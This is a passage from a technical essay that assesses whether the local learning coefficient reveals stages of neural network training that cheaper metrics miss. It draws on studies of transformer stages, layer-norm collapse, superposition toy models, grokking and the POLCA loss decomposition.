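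The 2024 version says that the Hessian misses two of the four boundaries, and the 2025 version says it misses three. Three fits the turning points better, because only the turn at about 120,000 steps is close to a boundary, the one at 126,000. Evenly spaced checkpoints are about 5,000 steps apart in this run, so that turn and the boundary are hard to distinguish. The turn at 20,000 steps is close to one of the candidate boundaries that appear under the looser tolerance.

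The counts depend heavily on what one accepts as detection. The disagreement during LR4 is more informative, because the LLC estimate fell by 44 while the curvature rose. If the estimate were only a version of the Hessian trace that takes more compute, as the quadratic calculation above suggested it might be, it should have risen too. Hoogland and colleagues' explanation is that the directions of greatest curvature dominate the Hessian statistics, while the LLC also reflects the many flatter ones.

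Without the gradient norm, another explanation remains possible. As noted earlier, estimates are too low when a checkpoint is not at a minimum. The regression network's learning rate increased until step 250,000 and then decreased. Larger steps could have kept the weights further from a minimum during LR4, lowering the estimate without any increase in degeneracy. If this explanation were right in its simplest form, the LLC should have started to recover at step 250,000, but its smoothed curve kept falling until step 320,000. A plot of the gradient norm at the same checkpoints would do much to settle the question.

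No Hessian comparison was made for the language model. Under its sampling settings, a direction also had to be steeper than in the other network to contribute fully to the LLC estimate. So the evidence that the LLC differs from curvature comes from the smaller and more artificial of the two networks.

### The three stages in which the coefficient falls

Murfet has said that in 2023, before this study, he used the free energy formula to predict stages in which the loss stays roughly constant while the LLC falls. He counts LM3, LR3 and LR4 as examples.

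LM3 is a poor example. The loss fell by 0.18 in 2,000 steps, a slightly faster rate per doubling than in the stages before and after it. The LLC fell by 1.57, about 3 per cent of its gain during LM1 and LM2. The division into stages depends heavily on this small dip, because without it LM2 and LM4 would be one long rise, perhaps with a near-plateau in the middle. Hoogland and colleagues also have no firm explanation for why the LLC fell. The first half of the induction circuit begins to form during LM3, and one would expect new structure to make the network more complex. They suggest that the interaction between heads may play a part.

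LR3 and LR4 fit the prediction much better. For the regression network, the changes can also be compared with the estimation noise. Each estimate combines ten sampling chains, and repeating it with new random numbers gives a standard deviation of 4.2, averaged over training. The difference between two independent estimates therefore has a standard deviation of about 5.9. LR4's fall is more than seven times that, and LR3's is about twice. The smoothed curve uses about seventeen evenly spaced checkpoints within LR3, so the trend there is more reliable than a comparison of two single estimates. LR5's rise of 3.56 is smaller than the standard deviation of one estimate.

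Hoogland and colleagues trained five regression networks with different random seeds. The stage boundaries move a little from run to run, but the stages come in the same order, so LR3 and LR4 are unlikely to be accidents of one run. This doesn't show that the LLC is needed to find them, because a metric that takes less compute would be just as consistent across seeds if it tracked the same change. The small shifts between runs could help test whether the LLC adds information. If the LLC boundary and some structural change both come late in the same runs, while the loss curve bends at the usual time, the LLC predicts something that the loss does not. Five runs are few for this test, and the study does not report such a comparison. For the language model, the 2024 version of the study divides a single run into stages, and the 2025 version adds more runs.

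### The layer-norm collapse

The regression network did change internally during LR3 and LR4. Its layer norms rescale the activations to a standard size and then multiply each of the 64 dimensions by a learned weight. Hoogland and colleagues found that many of these weights went rapidly to zero, which they call layer-norm collapse. The collapse was strongest in the last layer norm, just before the output, and the weights of the output matrix collapsed at the same time. As a result, the network's prediction came to depend on only a handful of dimensions. During LR4 the collapse spread to earlier layer norms, especially the one before the first attention block. Weight decay, which is normally used to push weights towards zero, did not cause the collapse, because this network was trained without it.

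A simplified calculation shows why this could lower the LLC. Let g be the layer-norm weight of one dimension, and let w₁ to w_k be the weights that read from it. Ignore biases and suppose that only the products g·wⱼ affect the output, with loss

(g·w₁ − c₁)² + … + (g·w_k − c_k)²

As long as g is not zero, the loss constrains k independent products, and λ is k/2. If the best solution ignores this dimension, so that every c is zero, and g has gone to zero while the w's have not, the loss becomes g²(w₁² + … + w_k²). This constrains only g and leaves the w's free, so λ is 1/2. With ten reading weights, λ falls from 5 to 1/2, and the loss need not change.

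Hoogland and colleagues don't know whether the collapse accounts for all of the fall in the LLC or only part of it. Their argument requires weights that are exactly zero in the limit of unlimited data, though in practice weights below some threshold can presumably be treated as zero.

The charge of redundancy depends on how easy the collapse is to see. The network has five vectors of layer-norm weights with 64 entries each, which can be read from a checkpoint without any data or a forward pass. These are only 320 of the network's 51,717 weights, so the overall weight norm could easily hide the change, but a separate norm for each vector would show it.

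The network's behaviour also changes during LR3 and LR4. Its predictions keep improving on typical inputs but get worse on inputs much larger than those in training. The loss on the training distribution changes little in these stages, but the loss on a batch of large inputs would reveal the worsening, and measuring it takes no more compute than an ordinary test loss.

### The validation dilemma

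Hoogland and colleagues validate a stage by finding a change in behaviour or structure that goes with it. The metrics that reveal these changes take little compute. Without such a change, the stage remains unexplained, and it may be real or may come from noise and the choice of tolerance. Their method therefore can't confirm a stage that these metrics miss, which makes the study hard to use as evidence that the LLC adds information.

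The metrics they used for the language model are a good illustration:

- At the end of LM1, the model's predictions come closest to plain bigram statistics, the frequencies with which one token follows another. The researchers compare predictions with a table of counts. At the same step the positional embedding, which tells the network where each token stands, first begins to matter. Until then, deleting it makes a negligible difference to the loss.
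- During LM2 the model gets much better at common sequences of three and four tokens. The score is the ratio of two average losses.
- During LM3, two heads in the first layer begin to attend to the immediately preceding token. The researchers measure this on random sequences.
- During LM4, two heads in the second layer begin to attend to what followed an earlier copy of the current token. In-context learning improves as well, and the score for that is a late token's loss minus an early token's loss.

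The scores for LM2 and in-context learning are just ratios or differences of per-token losses. Anyone who plots loss by position already has the in-context learning score.

One metric that takes little compute gave a signal well before the LLC did. It is calculated from the weight matrices alone and measures how strongly a first-layer head's output feeds into a second-layer head. Hoogland and colleagues found that the future induction heads begin to connect with first-layer heads near the start of LM2, thousands of steps before the LLC boundary that marks the induction circuit, at 6,500 steps. They conclude that the foundations of the circuit are in place long before there is any sign of it in the outputs or attention patterns.

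Validation by coincidence has a further weakness, because most of the matches are with a whole stage, which may last thousands of steps, rather than with a particular step. Even matches near a stage boundary can easily arise by chance. Suppose an unrelated metric has its most striking feature at a random point between steps 100 and 50,000, with each doubling of the step count equally likely to contain it. The chance that the feature lies within 10 per cent of one of the language model's four boundaries is about 13 per cent. With ten unrelated metrics, the chance of at least one such match is about 75 per cent.

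The evidence at step 900 is stronger, because two different measures change there in both networks. But this also favors the low-compute metrics, which agree across the two networks to the exact checkpoint, whereas the one-layer model's LLC curve has an additional boundary before step 900 and falls between steps 400 and 900. Hoogland and colleagues did not closely investigate the reason.

That fall belongs on the other side of the dilemma, with LR5 and LM5, the language model's unexplained fifth stage. The LLC rose by 1.77 over the 33,000 steps of LM5. Hoogland and colleagues warn that the estimates are noisy late in training, so they draw no conclusions from signs that LM5 might divide further. For LR5 they report only that the network converges. All three are weak candidates for any hidden stages that no cheap training metric would catch.

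### Murfet's reply, and how well it holds up

In reply, Murfet grants that each quiet stage may correspond to something simple, such as the size of the layer-norm weights, but argues that nobody would know beforehand to watch that signal "out of all the thousands of things you could measure". Without the LLC curve, a researcher would also have no reason to connect the signal with a change in how the network computes. The 2024 paper similarly argues in its conclusion that a stage may be easy to isolate with the right metric, but that choosing the metric depends on already knowing that the stage exists and something about what happens in it.

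I think this reply changes the argument for the LLC. The argument is now that the LLC helps people decide when to look, rather than that low-compute metrics contain no trace of the stage.

 That is a more modest claim, and a more plausible one.

The discovery of the induction circuit counts against Murfet's argument, because earlier researchers found that transition from the bump in the loss, the in-context learning score and the attention patterns before anyone had estimated an LLC for such a model. The layer-norm collapse supports the argument better, since nobody seems to have been looking for it.

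Even there, "thousands" overstates the difficulty. The regression network stores its weights in 26 blocks, such as the positional embedding or the output matrix of one layer, and five of the blocks are the layer-norm weight vectors. Someone who plotted the norm of every block by default would have 26 curves, and the collapse should stand out in at least one of them, even without any prior theory about layer norms. Murfet's second point is stronger, because many of the 26 curves would probably move during training and nothing in them indicates which movements matter to the computation. A fall of 44 in the LLC while the loss is nearly flat does suggest that something substantial is happening, but it doesn't show where, so Hoogland and colleagues still had to search for the collapse.

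The study does not include a direct test, which would give one group of researchers the default curves and another group the same curves plus the LLC, then compare which periods each group chose to investigate.

In the 2024 version, Hoogland and colleagues also use a rival method, essential dynamics, which needs no list of metrics either. They record each checkpoint's outputs on a fixed set of inputs and use principal component analysis to reduce the outputs to the three directions in which they vary most. This represents training as a curve in three dimensions. They then look for sharp turns, or places where the curve seems to circle a fixed point, that occur at the same time in every two-dimensional view. The method requires only ordinary passes through the network, with no sampling of weights.

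For the language model, the method identifies steps 7,000 and 17,700, close to the LLC boundaries at 6,500 and 17,000. The fixed points are also partly interpretable. The first favours ending the current word and starting a new one, and the second strongly favours continuing repeated sequences. For the regression network, the method identifies steps 2,500, 34,500, 106,100 and 168,900. Hoogland and colleagues take the first three as support for the boundaries at 1,000, 40,000 and 126,000, and the fourth as a hint of a further division within LR4.

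So a method that uses no LLC estimates found something near five of the eight boundaries, including, in each network, one that the average loss does not show. But the matches are loose. The first regression turn comes at 2.5 times the step number of its boundary, and the third comes about 20,000 steps early. The method found nothing at the ends of LM1 and LM3, and the researchers did not use it to analyse LM5 or LR5. A known problem with curves of this kind is that a purely random walk also produces smooth loops and turning points under the same analysis. Requiring a turn in all views at once guards against this. Hoogland and colleagues used the method to corroborate boundaries they had taken from the LLC, and do not report how well it would have divided training by itself.

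## Toy models and grokking, where the change is known in advance

In very small networks, researchers know from the mathematics, or from looking at the weights, what change to expect, and can check whether the LLC moves with it. Hoogland and colleagues instead started from the LLC curve and searched for changes to explain it. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* identifies very small networks as the easiest place to confirm theoretically predicted transitions. These networks are also useful for testing whether a metric that takes less compute would have found the same change.

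### Polygons in the toy model of superposition

Superposition is the storage of more features than a network has dimensions for. Researchers at Anthropic built a toy model of it in 2022, and Zhongtian Chen and colleagues studied a version small enough for exact calculation in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. The network takes in six numbers, compresses them to two, and tries to restore all six:

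output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is a two-dimensional vector that represents one feature, and b holds six biases, for a total of 18 parameters. Each training example has only one non-zero input out of six.

Chen and colleagues proved that the gradient is zero when the arrows form certain regular polygons. In a pentagon, five arrows point to the corners and the sixth has length zero, so the network does not represent the sixth feature. It can lower its loss slightly by always outputting that feature's average value, 1/12. In a hexagon, the network represents all six features.

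| Arrangement | Loss | Exact λ | Estimated λ (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, one of two ignored features at its average | 0.104 | not known | 5.8 (1.5) |
| Pentagon | 0.069 | 7 | 7.7 (0.9) |
| Pentagon, ignored feature at its average | 0.062 | 8.5 | 9.9 (1.3) |
| Hexagon | 0.048 | 8.5 | 9.0 (0.6) |

Here, the exact λ is half the number of independent directions in which a small change to the weights raises the loss. The hexagon has 17 such directions out of 18, because only rotating the whole hexagon leaves the loss unchanged, so its λ is 8.5. The plain pentagon has three fewer, because the unused arrow and its bias can move a little without affecting the loss, so its λ is 7. The estimates are somewhat too high, and one of them, 9.9, exceeds the maximum of 9 for a network with 18 weights, but they rank the plain pentagon below the two arrangements with a higher λ.

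For a Bayesian learner, the free energy formula predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 601 samples. This agrees with direct sampling of the posterior, where the switch occurred between 600 and 700. The prediction depends on an approximation of the smaller terms. With loss and λ alone, the formula would give about 445.

Ordinary training never made that switch in Chen and colleagues' experiments. To make other transitions easier to observe, they started training close to a square with a high loss. Eight of 30 random seeds, roughly a quarter, then had a transition, and the paper shows all eight runs. In each run, the loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped suddenly, and the estimated LLC jumped at every drop. They call the two curves "opposing staircases".

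Every jump in the LLC coincided with a drop in the loss, so the LLC revealed no new boundaries. By the formula for the loss, each of the 18 known families of critical points has its own loss level, so the height of a plateau identifies the arrangement, although neighbouring levels can differ by as little as 0.007. The loss can therefore distinguish the hexagon from the second kind of pentagon, which have the same λ. Plotting the six arrows would also show the arrangement.

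The LLC added a link to the theory by showing that training moved from inaccurate, highly degenerate solutions to accurate, less degenerate ones, as the free energy formula would suggest. Showing this link was the purpose of the study. It is a good reason to trust the LLC as a measurement, but a poor argument for measuring it alongside a loss curve.

Chen and colleagues used the same sampler settings throughout training, and their LLC estimates were negative at the most degenerate squares because the sampler moved to arrangements with a lower loss. For the better estimates in the table, they chose the step size by hand for each group of polygons, ran chains of 10,000 steps instead of 500, and discarded any chain in which more than 5 per cent of the samples had a lower loss than the starting point. They could not do this during training because they did not know beforehand which polygon a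 run would visit. They also smoothed the LLC over six measurements taken 30 epochs apart (an epoch is one pass through the training data), so their curves can't show whether the loss or the LLC changes first on a finer timescale than that.

### Twenty seeds and a sparsity sweep

A test posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026 used the same kind of toy model but a different event, a jump in the effective rank of W. Effective rank is a continuous measure of how many dimensions a matrix uses. In the expected pattern, it stays near 1.81 for a while and then jumps to 2.00. Only about a quarter of 20 seeds with identical settings followed this pattern. In those runs, the LLC was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen moments of the same run.

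This supports the LLC a little, though it rests on about five runs. The rank jump comes late in training, so if the LLC rises over a run, it will be higher at the jump than at a random moment even if the two are unrelated. A fairer control would compare the jump with equally late moments in runs that had no jump.

The same test found that the network's features emerged at around step 700, well before the rank jump, and that the LLC changed with the rank jump but not with the emergence. Someone watching only the LLC would therefore have missed the emergence, which is arguably the more interesting event. Effective rank and the lengths of the arrows show both events, and they take almost no compute because W has only two rows.

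The post argues against the LLC mainly by varying the sparsity, the share of inputs in which a given feature is absent. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network kept two features, one for each dimension, without superposition. Yet the LLC drifted about three times as far over training as it did at 0.7. The post concludes that LLC drift does not track the formation of circuits.

That conclusion is right about drift, but few proponents have claimed otherwise. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), another version of the stage study, sets boundaries by the shape of the LLC curve, not by its total change. A network that learns to store two features has also learned something, so its LLC should change. A test of the original claim would apply the plateau rule to the runs at 0.3 and count the boundaries it finds where nothing happened.

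The factor of three may partly reflect scale. A feature present in 70 per cent of inputs contributes about 2.3 times as much to the average curvature as one present in 30 per cent. If the sampler settings make the estimate follow curvature, this difference alone could more than double the drift. The sweep is still a useful warning for anyone comparing the size of LLC changes across datasets.

Scale very likely had this effect in an experiment in Lakkapragada (2025), *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*. The paper estimates the LLC for polynomials fitted to 500 data points, with inputs between −1 and 1, between −0.75 and 0.75, or between −0.5 and 0.5. The expected λ is half the degree in every case, but the estimates were lower, and lower still for narrower ranges. Low curvature is a more likely explanation than the paper's suggestion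 that a restricted range lets different polynomials coincide, because two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval. For evenly spread inputs, the curvature along the coefficient of x¹⁰ is proportional to the average of x²⁰, which is about 0.05 on the widest range and 0.00000005 on the narrowest. A direction that flat has almost no effect on the sampler, so the estimate leaves it out even though the exact λ includes it.

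Estimates of the learning coefficient λ can also be fairly accurate. For a linear network that multiplies two low-rank matrices, the exact λ is a known quadratic function of the rank. Lakkapragada's estimates reproduce the shape of this curve but are about 11 to 13 per cent too low.

Lakkapragada also trained 60 toy models of superposition to see whether changes in free energy predict how long a transition takes. Lakkapragada identified the transitions by drops in the training loss, so the experiment could not test whether the LLC detects transitions that the loss misses. The fitted relationship sloped upwards with one way of detecting drops and downwards with another, and Lakkapragada calls the result inconclusive.

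### Grokking as a test case

The drops in the superposition model appear in the training loss by construction, so the model is a poor setting for finding changes that the training loss doesn't show. Grokking is a better setting. A network that groks fits its training data early, performs badly on new data for a long time, and then improves sharply on new data while its training accuracy stays the same. The training loss is already low by then, and the test accuracy independently shows when the change happened.

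The standard task is modular addition. The network receives two whole numbers a and b below a prime p and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. It can either memorise the pairs it has seen or learn a method that works for all pairs.

Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition*, first compared networks after training. The estimated LLC grew in proportion to p for networks that had learned the general method. It grew roughly as p², much like the number of entries to memorise, for networks trained on a random table, which can only be memorised. The estimates for modular addition were within a factor of two of the theoretical values. The LLC can therefore distinguish memorising from generalising without test data, which Järviniemi presents as the attraction of the result.

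A network can learn several copies of the general method at once, each in its own part of the weight space. At the largest prime Panickssery and Vaintrob tried, the number of copies varied from four to seven between runs, yet the LLC estimates stayed within about 10 per cent of each other. Unlike the LLC estimates, they expect a simple curvature count based on Hessian eigenvalues either to grow with the number of copies or to fall to zero.

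The results during training are less convincing. They report that the LLC follows the test loss closely, even though they calculate it from training data alone. To keep the sampler from drifting towards lower loss, they let it move only at right angles to the gradient. A reader objected that the plots show no clear sign of when generalisation begins. The LLC does start to rise more steeply around then, but the training loss is still falling, which might explain the rise. The experiment cannot rule this out, because their networks learned so efficiently that memorising and generalising overlapped.

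### The learning coefficient beside the Hessian trace

Ben Cullen and colleagues separate the two phases much better in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. They trained a two-layer network with 1,024 hidden units that square their inputs, on 40 per cent of the pairs for p = 53, and repeated the run with 100 random seeds. They plotted loss, accuracy and the Hessian trace alongside the LLC. They estimated the trace by Hutchinson's method, which averages vᵀHv over random vectors v, here 100 per estimate, without computing the full Hessian. Each LLC estimate took 2,100 sampling steps.

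| Period | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | LLC | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | near its maximum almost at once | poor | rises to a peak | rises to a peak |
| Generalising | unchanged | rises sharply | falls | falls |
| Afterwards | unchanged | unchanged | falls further, then levels off | rises |

The LLC therefore changes considerably while training accuracy does not, so it reveals a change that training accuracy alone would miss. The curve also kept its shape when Cullen and colleagues varied the prime, the width, the learning rate and the weight decay.

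But the Hessian trace shows the same change. The LLC and the trace both peak before validation accuracy rises and then fall together, and Cullen and colleagues do not report that either one leads. Their curves are averaged over seeds that generalise at different times, which blurs any small lead. Plotting the time between the two peaks for each of the 100 runs would show whether one usually comes first. Cullen and colleagues also note that the LLC closely mirrors the validation loss, so anyone with held-out data can follow the transition with ordinary forward passes. The LLC might be more useful where there is no suitable held-out data, but the trace doesn't need any either.

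After validation accuracy levels off, the LLC keeps falling while the trace rises. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay keeps simplifying the network's internal representation while the remaining directions get steeper. If so, the LLC reflects a simplification that doesn't show up in the loss, accuracy or trace.

Nobody has confirmed this simplification by another method, though, such as counting the hidden units that still matter or removing units one at a time to see how many the network needs. Some of the rise in the trace could also come from rescaling alone, which changes the Hessian but not λ. And as the quadratic formula showed earlier, the estimate can fall while the trace rises if the curvature becomes concentrated in fewer directions, which the full set of Hessian eigenvalues would also reveal. The divergence is good evidence that the LLC estimate does not just track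 the trace, but weaker evidence that it contains information beyond curvature.

The observed fall in the LLC is an experimental finding that the study's formulas for λ don't predict. Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move from a solution with higher λ to one with lower λ. But for p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units, their formulas give a λ of no more than ½ · 53 · 1,024 = 27,136 for memorising and a higher λ, ½ · 1,024 · 158 = 80,896, for a typical generalising solution. The two numbers are not really comparable, because the first is for a frozen hidden layer and counts only output weights, while the second counts both layers. Cullen and colleagues do allow for solutions that effectively use fewer hidden units, but the network would have to use fewer than 344 of its 1,024 to bring the second number below the first.

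### What the weight norm and other cheap metrics show

Where training uses weight decay, the weight norm is an obvious alternative metric. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) tracked it in six configurations with different architectures, activation functions and regularisation. In all six, the norm dropped quickly from its initial value, and the network grokked near the bottom of that drop. Across the five models of width 512, the root-mean-square weight at the moment of grokking was 0.0219, with a standard deviation of 0.0032. The initial values were between about 0.1 and 0.4. The study concludes that each model size has a threshold norm below which the general solution becomes accessible, and that the activation function only affects how quickly the norm reaches that threshold.

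If this is right, a researcher can tell when to expect grokking from a single number that takes almost no compute. However, the norm hardly changes over a long stretch of training near the bottom of its decline, so networks that grok at similar norms can do so at quite different times. The threshold also depends on the network's width, so a researcher has to measure it again for each new width.

Cullen and colleagues also used weight decay, so the weight norm may well have fallen together with the LLC in their runs, but they did not plot the norm. Until someone plots both on the same axes, it is hard to know whether the LLC gives an earlier or clearer signal than the norm.

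Turning weight decay off would help to separate them, because it would no longer push the norm down. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) uses such runs and tracks several metrics that need little compute, including the norm, activation sparsity (how often units are nearly inactive) and weight entropy (how evenly the sizes of the weights are spread). Another metric perturbs the weights slightly and sums the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. It resembles the LLC but needs no Langevin sampling, so it would make a strong baseline for the LLC on these runs.

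A rise or fall in the LLC is also hard to interpret without one of these other metrics. The LLC rises as the superposition model represents more features, and falls as a grokking network generalises. *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers* reports another fall as the attention heads of a small transformer specialise in different parts of a task. The network acquires structure in all three cases, so the direction of the change does not show whether structure is forming.

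### Can the coefficient predict when a network will grok?

Cullen and colleagues come close to testing whether the LLC adds information when they vary the learning rate. They measure the severity of grokking as the average gap between training and validation accuracy over a run, counting only runs that end with at least 95 per cent validation accuracy. Larger learning rates gave less severe grokking and a lower peak LLC, which fits their account that large steps keep the network out of regions with a high LLC. But severity and peak LLC both depend on the learning rate, which whoever runs the training already knows. To add information, the peak LLC would have to predict severity among runs with the same learning rate.

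Lakkapragada's data come closer to allowing such a test. Of 500 networks trained on modular addition with p = 53, 168 grokked, and Lakkapragada estimated the LLC of each of these once before and once after grokking. The hypothesis, borrowed from the chemistry of reaction rates, was that the time between memorising and generalising depends exponentially on the change in free energy. The fitted line had the expected slope, but the free energy change explained little of the variation.

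A poor fit is perhaps unsurprising. In chemistry, the rate of a reaction depends on the height of the energy barrier between two states, and the energy difference between the states doesn't determine that rate. Lakkapragada lists estimating the barrier for grokking as future work. Even a close fit would not have been a forecast, because the free energy change includes the LLC after grokking, which nobody can know beforehand.

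The same runs could support a better analysis. Lakkapragada stored training and validation loss and accuracy at 100 points in every run, and an LLC estimate from before grokking. The 168 networks trained on the same task should be enough for the strict test of prediction described at the start, with the time to grokking as the event to predict.

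## How much can be found by splitting up the loss

Grokking is easy to follow because researchers know which event to look for. When they don't know, they can still split the average loss into parts and look for changes in each, without sampling nearby weights. Critics who think the loss already contains what the LLC shows may mean these parts as well as the averaged curve, so a fair test compares the LLC with the best analysis of this kind.

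### Per-token losses and grammar scores

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) split the loss by token in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a study of the induction circuit in 34 transformers. At each checkpoint, they recorded the loss on the same 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, and used principal component analysis to reduce these per-token losses to two dimensions. In models with more than one layer, the path of training through these two dimensions turned abruptly during the period when induction heads formed. One-layer models, which cannot form the circuit, had no such turn. The timing is rough for the largest models because they had only 15 checkpoints.

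Losses on single tokens hinted at what had changed. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the networks got much better at completing "Dursleys", a name that occurs several times. They got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had always come before "Dursley" earlier in the text. These two changes partly cancel in an average, but the averaged loss still has its well-known bump at this boundary. The per-token losses therefore helped explain a boundary that was already visible.

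Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found two changes inside one visible drop. They trained BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, with three random seeds. In each run, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. To locate an abrupt change in a curve f, they took the step t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Chen and colleagues defined a break as the training step where a score's slope increases most, and looked for breaks in two scores. One measures how well the attention heads pick out grammatical relations, such as that between a verb and its object, in news articles that linguists had annotated for syntax. The other measures how often the network prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair. The attention score's break came at the start of the drop in loss, and the grammar score's break came later in the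 same drop. When they penalised attention between grammatically related words throughout training, neither break clearly appeared, which suggests that the grammatical ability depends on the attention pattern or on something closely tied to it.

The loss curve alone would have suggested a single event. But the two scores require syntactically annotated text and a grammar test, so someone had to suspect beforehand that syntax was worth tracking. Chen and colleagues also plotted the intrinsic dimension, a complexity measure estimated from distances between nearest neighbours. It fell for most of training but rose between the two breaks. Proponents of the LLC hope to get this kind of signal from it, and measuring the intrinsic dimension doesn't require grammatical labels or sampled weights.

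### States from logged statistics

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, divided training into stages using many statistics together rather than any one curve. At each checkpoint, for 40 random seeds per task, they computed 14 statistics of the weights, including norms, means, variances and the singular values of the weight matrices. They then fitted a hidden Markov model to the results. In such a model, training is always in one of a few unobserved states, each with its own typical statistics, and the next state depends only on the present one. They used the fitted model to assign every checkpoint to a state.

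On modular addition, runs with different seeds moved through different sequences of states. The fastest runs went straight from the initial state to the one where the network generalises, and the weight norm fell by 1.68 standard deviations. Slower runs passed through other states first, after the norm fell by 0.59 or 2.08 standard deviations. The share of checkpoints that a run spent in each state explained 97.7 per cent of the variance in how long it took to generalise.

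That figure is less impressive than it sounds. If all runs have the same length and generalise when they reach the same state, the share of time a run spends before that state determines its time to generalise almost by definition. Hu and colleagues say they are not forecasting convergence from earlier steps.

A hidden Markov model with several states will also divide a run in which nothing abrupt happens. When Hu and colleagues trained an image classifier with standard settings, all 40 runs went through the same sequence of states while the weight norms grew steadily. The boundaries between states seem to mark points along a gradual drift. The choice of statistics also matters. Hu and colleagues left out layer norms, so they would not have tracked the layer-norm weights that collapsed in the regression transformer. This supports Murfet's reply that one has to know which metric to watch.

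### How POLCA splits the loss

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2026), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split the loss by token and by direction in weight space. They split it by direction because one token can depend on several abilities. For example, to get a digit of a sum right, a network may have to add two digits and carry a one. If it learns these at different times, the loss on that token drops twice, and both drops may go unnoticed.

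Their method is called projection-oriented loss change allocation (POLCA). It works on saved checkpoints, in five steps:

1. At regular intervals in training, find the direction in which the average loss curves most, leaving out directions already chosen. Afterwards, discard any direction along which the movement of the weights raised the average loss over the whole run, since it probably reflects oscillation and not learning.
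2. For each token, each direction and each pair of successive checkpoints, estimate how much of the change in that token's loss came from movement along that direction:

   slope × distance + ½ × curvature × distance²

Here the slope and curvature are those of the token's loss along the direction, and the distance is how far the weights moved along it. Adding up these contributions over training gives a curve for every token and direction, called the projected loss. For each direction, the method drops the tokens whose projected loss rises and clusters the rest by the shape of their curves, using HDBSCAN, which leaves outliers unassigned. It then finds the break in each curve with the rule that Chen and colleagues used. A cluster has a "hidden breakthrough" if its breaks come, on average, after the ordinary loss has flattened.

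Suppose a token's loss has a slope of −5 and a curvature of 100 along some direction, and the weights move 0.02 that way. The slope changes the loss by −0.1 and the curvature by +0.02, so POLCA attributes a fall of 0.08 to this movement. The token's actual loss may still be the same as before, if movement in another direction raised it by 0.08.

### Carrying digits

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried POLCA on a transformer with about 9.5 million weights that adds two three-digit numbers. They followed 5,000 output digits from 1,250 problems over 10,000 training steps, using 50 directions. They knew each digit's place in the sum and whether a one had been carried into it. The clusters were formed without these labels, so they could use the labels to check them.

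Clustering the plain loss curves of individual tokens recovered the digit's place fairly well, but not whether the digit involved a carry. The best cluster contained 51 per cent carries, hardly more than the 45 to 50 per cent expected in a random selection of tens and hundreds digits. According to Kangaslahti and colleagues, digits with and without a carry do not have clearly different loss curves even when separated by the correct label, so someone who had guessed the right kinds of token and plotted the loss for each would still have seen little difference.

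| Curves used for clustering | Carries in the purest cluster | Share of carries that this cluster captures | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 51% | 77% | 0% |
| Change in loss per token | 52% | 96% | 0% |
| Squared slope along each direction | 66% | 95% | 28% |
| Loss change due to single weights | 79% | 77% | 2% |
| POLCA without the curvature term | 95% | 77% | 31% |
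| POLCA | 97% | 74% | 36% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 66% | 3% |

The comparison with plain loss somewhat favours POLCA. Plain loss gives one set of two clusters, while POLCA gives a new set for every direction, and the table reports the purest cluster from all of these sets. A cluster of at least 150 tokens that is 97 per cent carries could not arise by luck, but the squared slopes and the single weights are fairer baselines because they also have 50 sets to choose from. Kangaslahti and colleagues also chose their clustering settings and directions by what worked best on this task, where they knew the answer.

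With random directions (last row), POLCA still finds a cluster that is 90 per cent carries. Much of the separation of the data therefore comes from splitting the loss by direction at all, whichever directions are used. But random directions give almost no hidden breakthroughs. The late breaks appear mainly along directions of high curvature.

Chen and colleagues applied their rule for finding breaks to rising scores, where it finds the start of the change. Applied as printed to a falling loss, it finds the step at which the fall levels off. A drop that began before step 1,000, where Kangaslahti and colleagues take the ordinary loss to have flattened, could therefore count as hidden if it ended after it.

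This result partly supports both sides of the dispute. Proponents of the LLC are right that a smooth average loss can hide changes, and here even the loss curves of single tokens hid one. But POLCA found it using losses, gradients and curvature at checkpoints on the training path, without sampling nearby weights. It also grouped the affected data, which a single LLC for the whole network cannot do.

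It is less clear that the network learned to carry at the moment of the break. As in the worked example, the loss can fall along one direction while rising along another, leaving the network no better at predicting those digits. Kangaslahti and colleagues check their clusters against labels, but a stronger test would undo the movement along the relevant direction and see whether the network stops carrying correctly while still adding digits that need no carry.

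### Wikipedia text, and the cost of POLCA

The second network has about 40 million weights and was trained on English Wikipedia for 14,000 steps. Kangaslahti and colleagues used 30 directions and 12,600 tokens. They discarded four directions because the average loss rose along them. Of the remaining 26 directions, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster consists of commas after a parenthetical phrase. Another contains appositives (phrases that rename the noun before them). Its projected loss moves in the opposite direction to that of similar phrases that are not appositives. Clustering the plain losses gave only two groups, padding tokens and the continuations of nouns, with no breaks except very early in training.

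The evidence from Wikipedia is weaker than the evidence from arithmetic, because nobody knows the correct clusters for Wikipedia. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose each cluster's final label by reading the ten examples nearest its centre. A good label shows that the tokens have something in common, but not that the network learned to handle them at the break.

POLCA takes a lot of compute. The paper gives no running time, but its settings allow a rough estimate. The Wikipedia experiment uses 12,600 tokens at 70 checkpoints, which requires 882,000 gradients if one computes them separately. The training run used 896,000 sequences, so the analysis would need about as many backward passes as the training, not counting the work of finding the directions. Recording only the losses of the same tokens would take forward passes on about a hundred sequences per checkpoint, which in total is less than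 1 per cent of the number used in training.

For the addition network, the same count gives about four times as many backward passes for the analysis as for training, assuming one reading every 20 steps, as in the paper's text. The paper's list of settings gives one every 5 steps, which would raise this to about 16 times as many.

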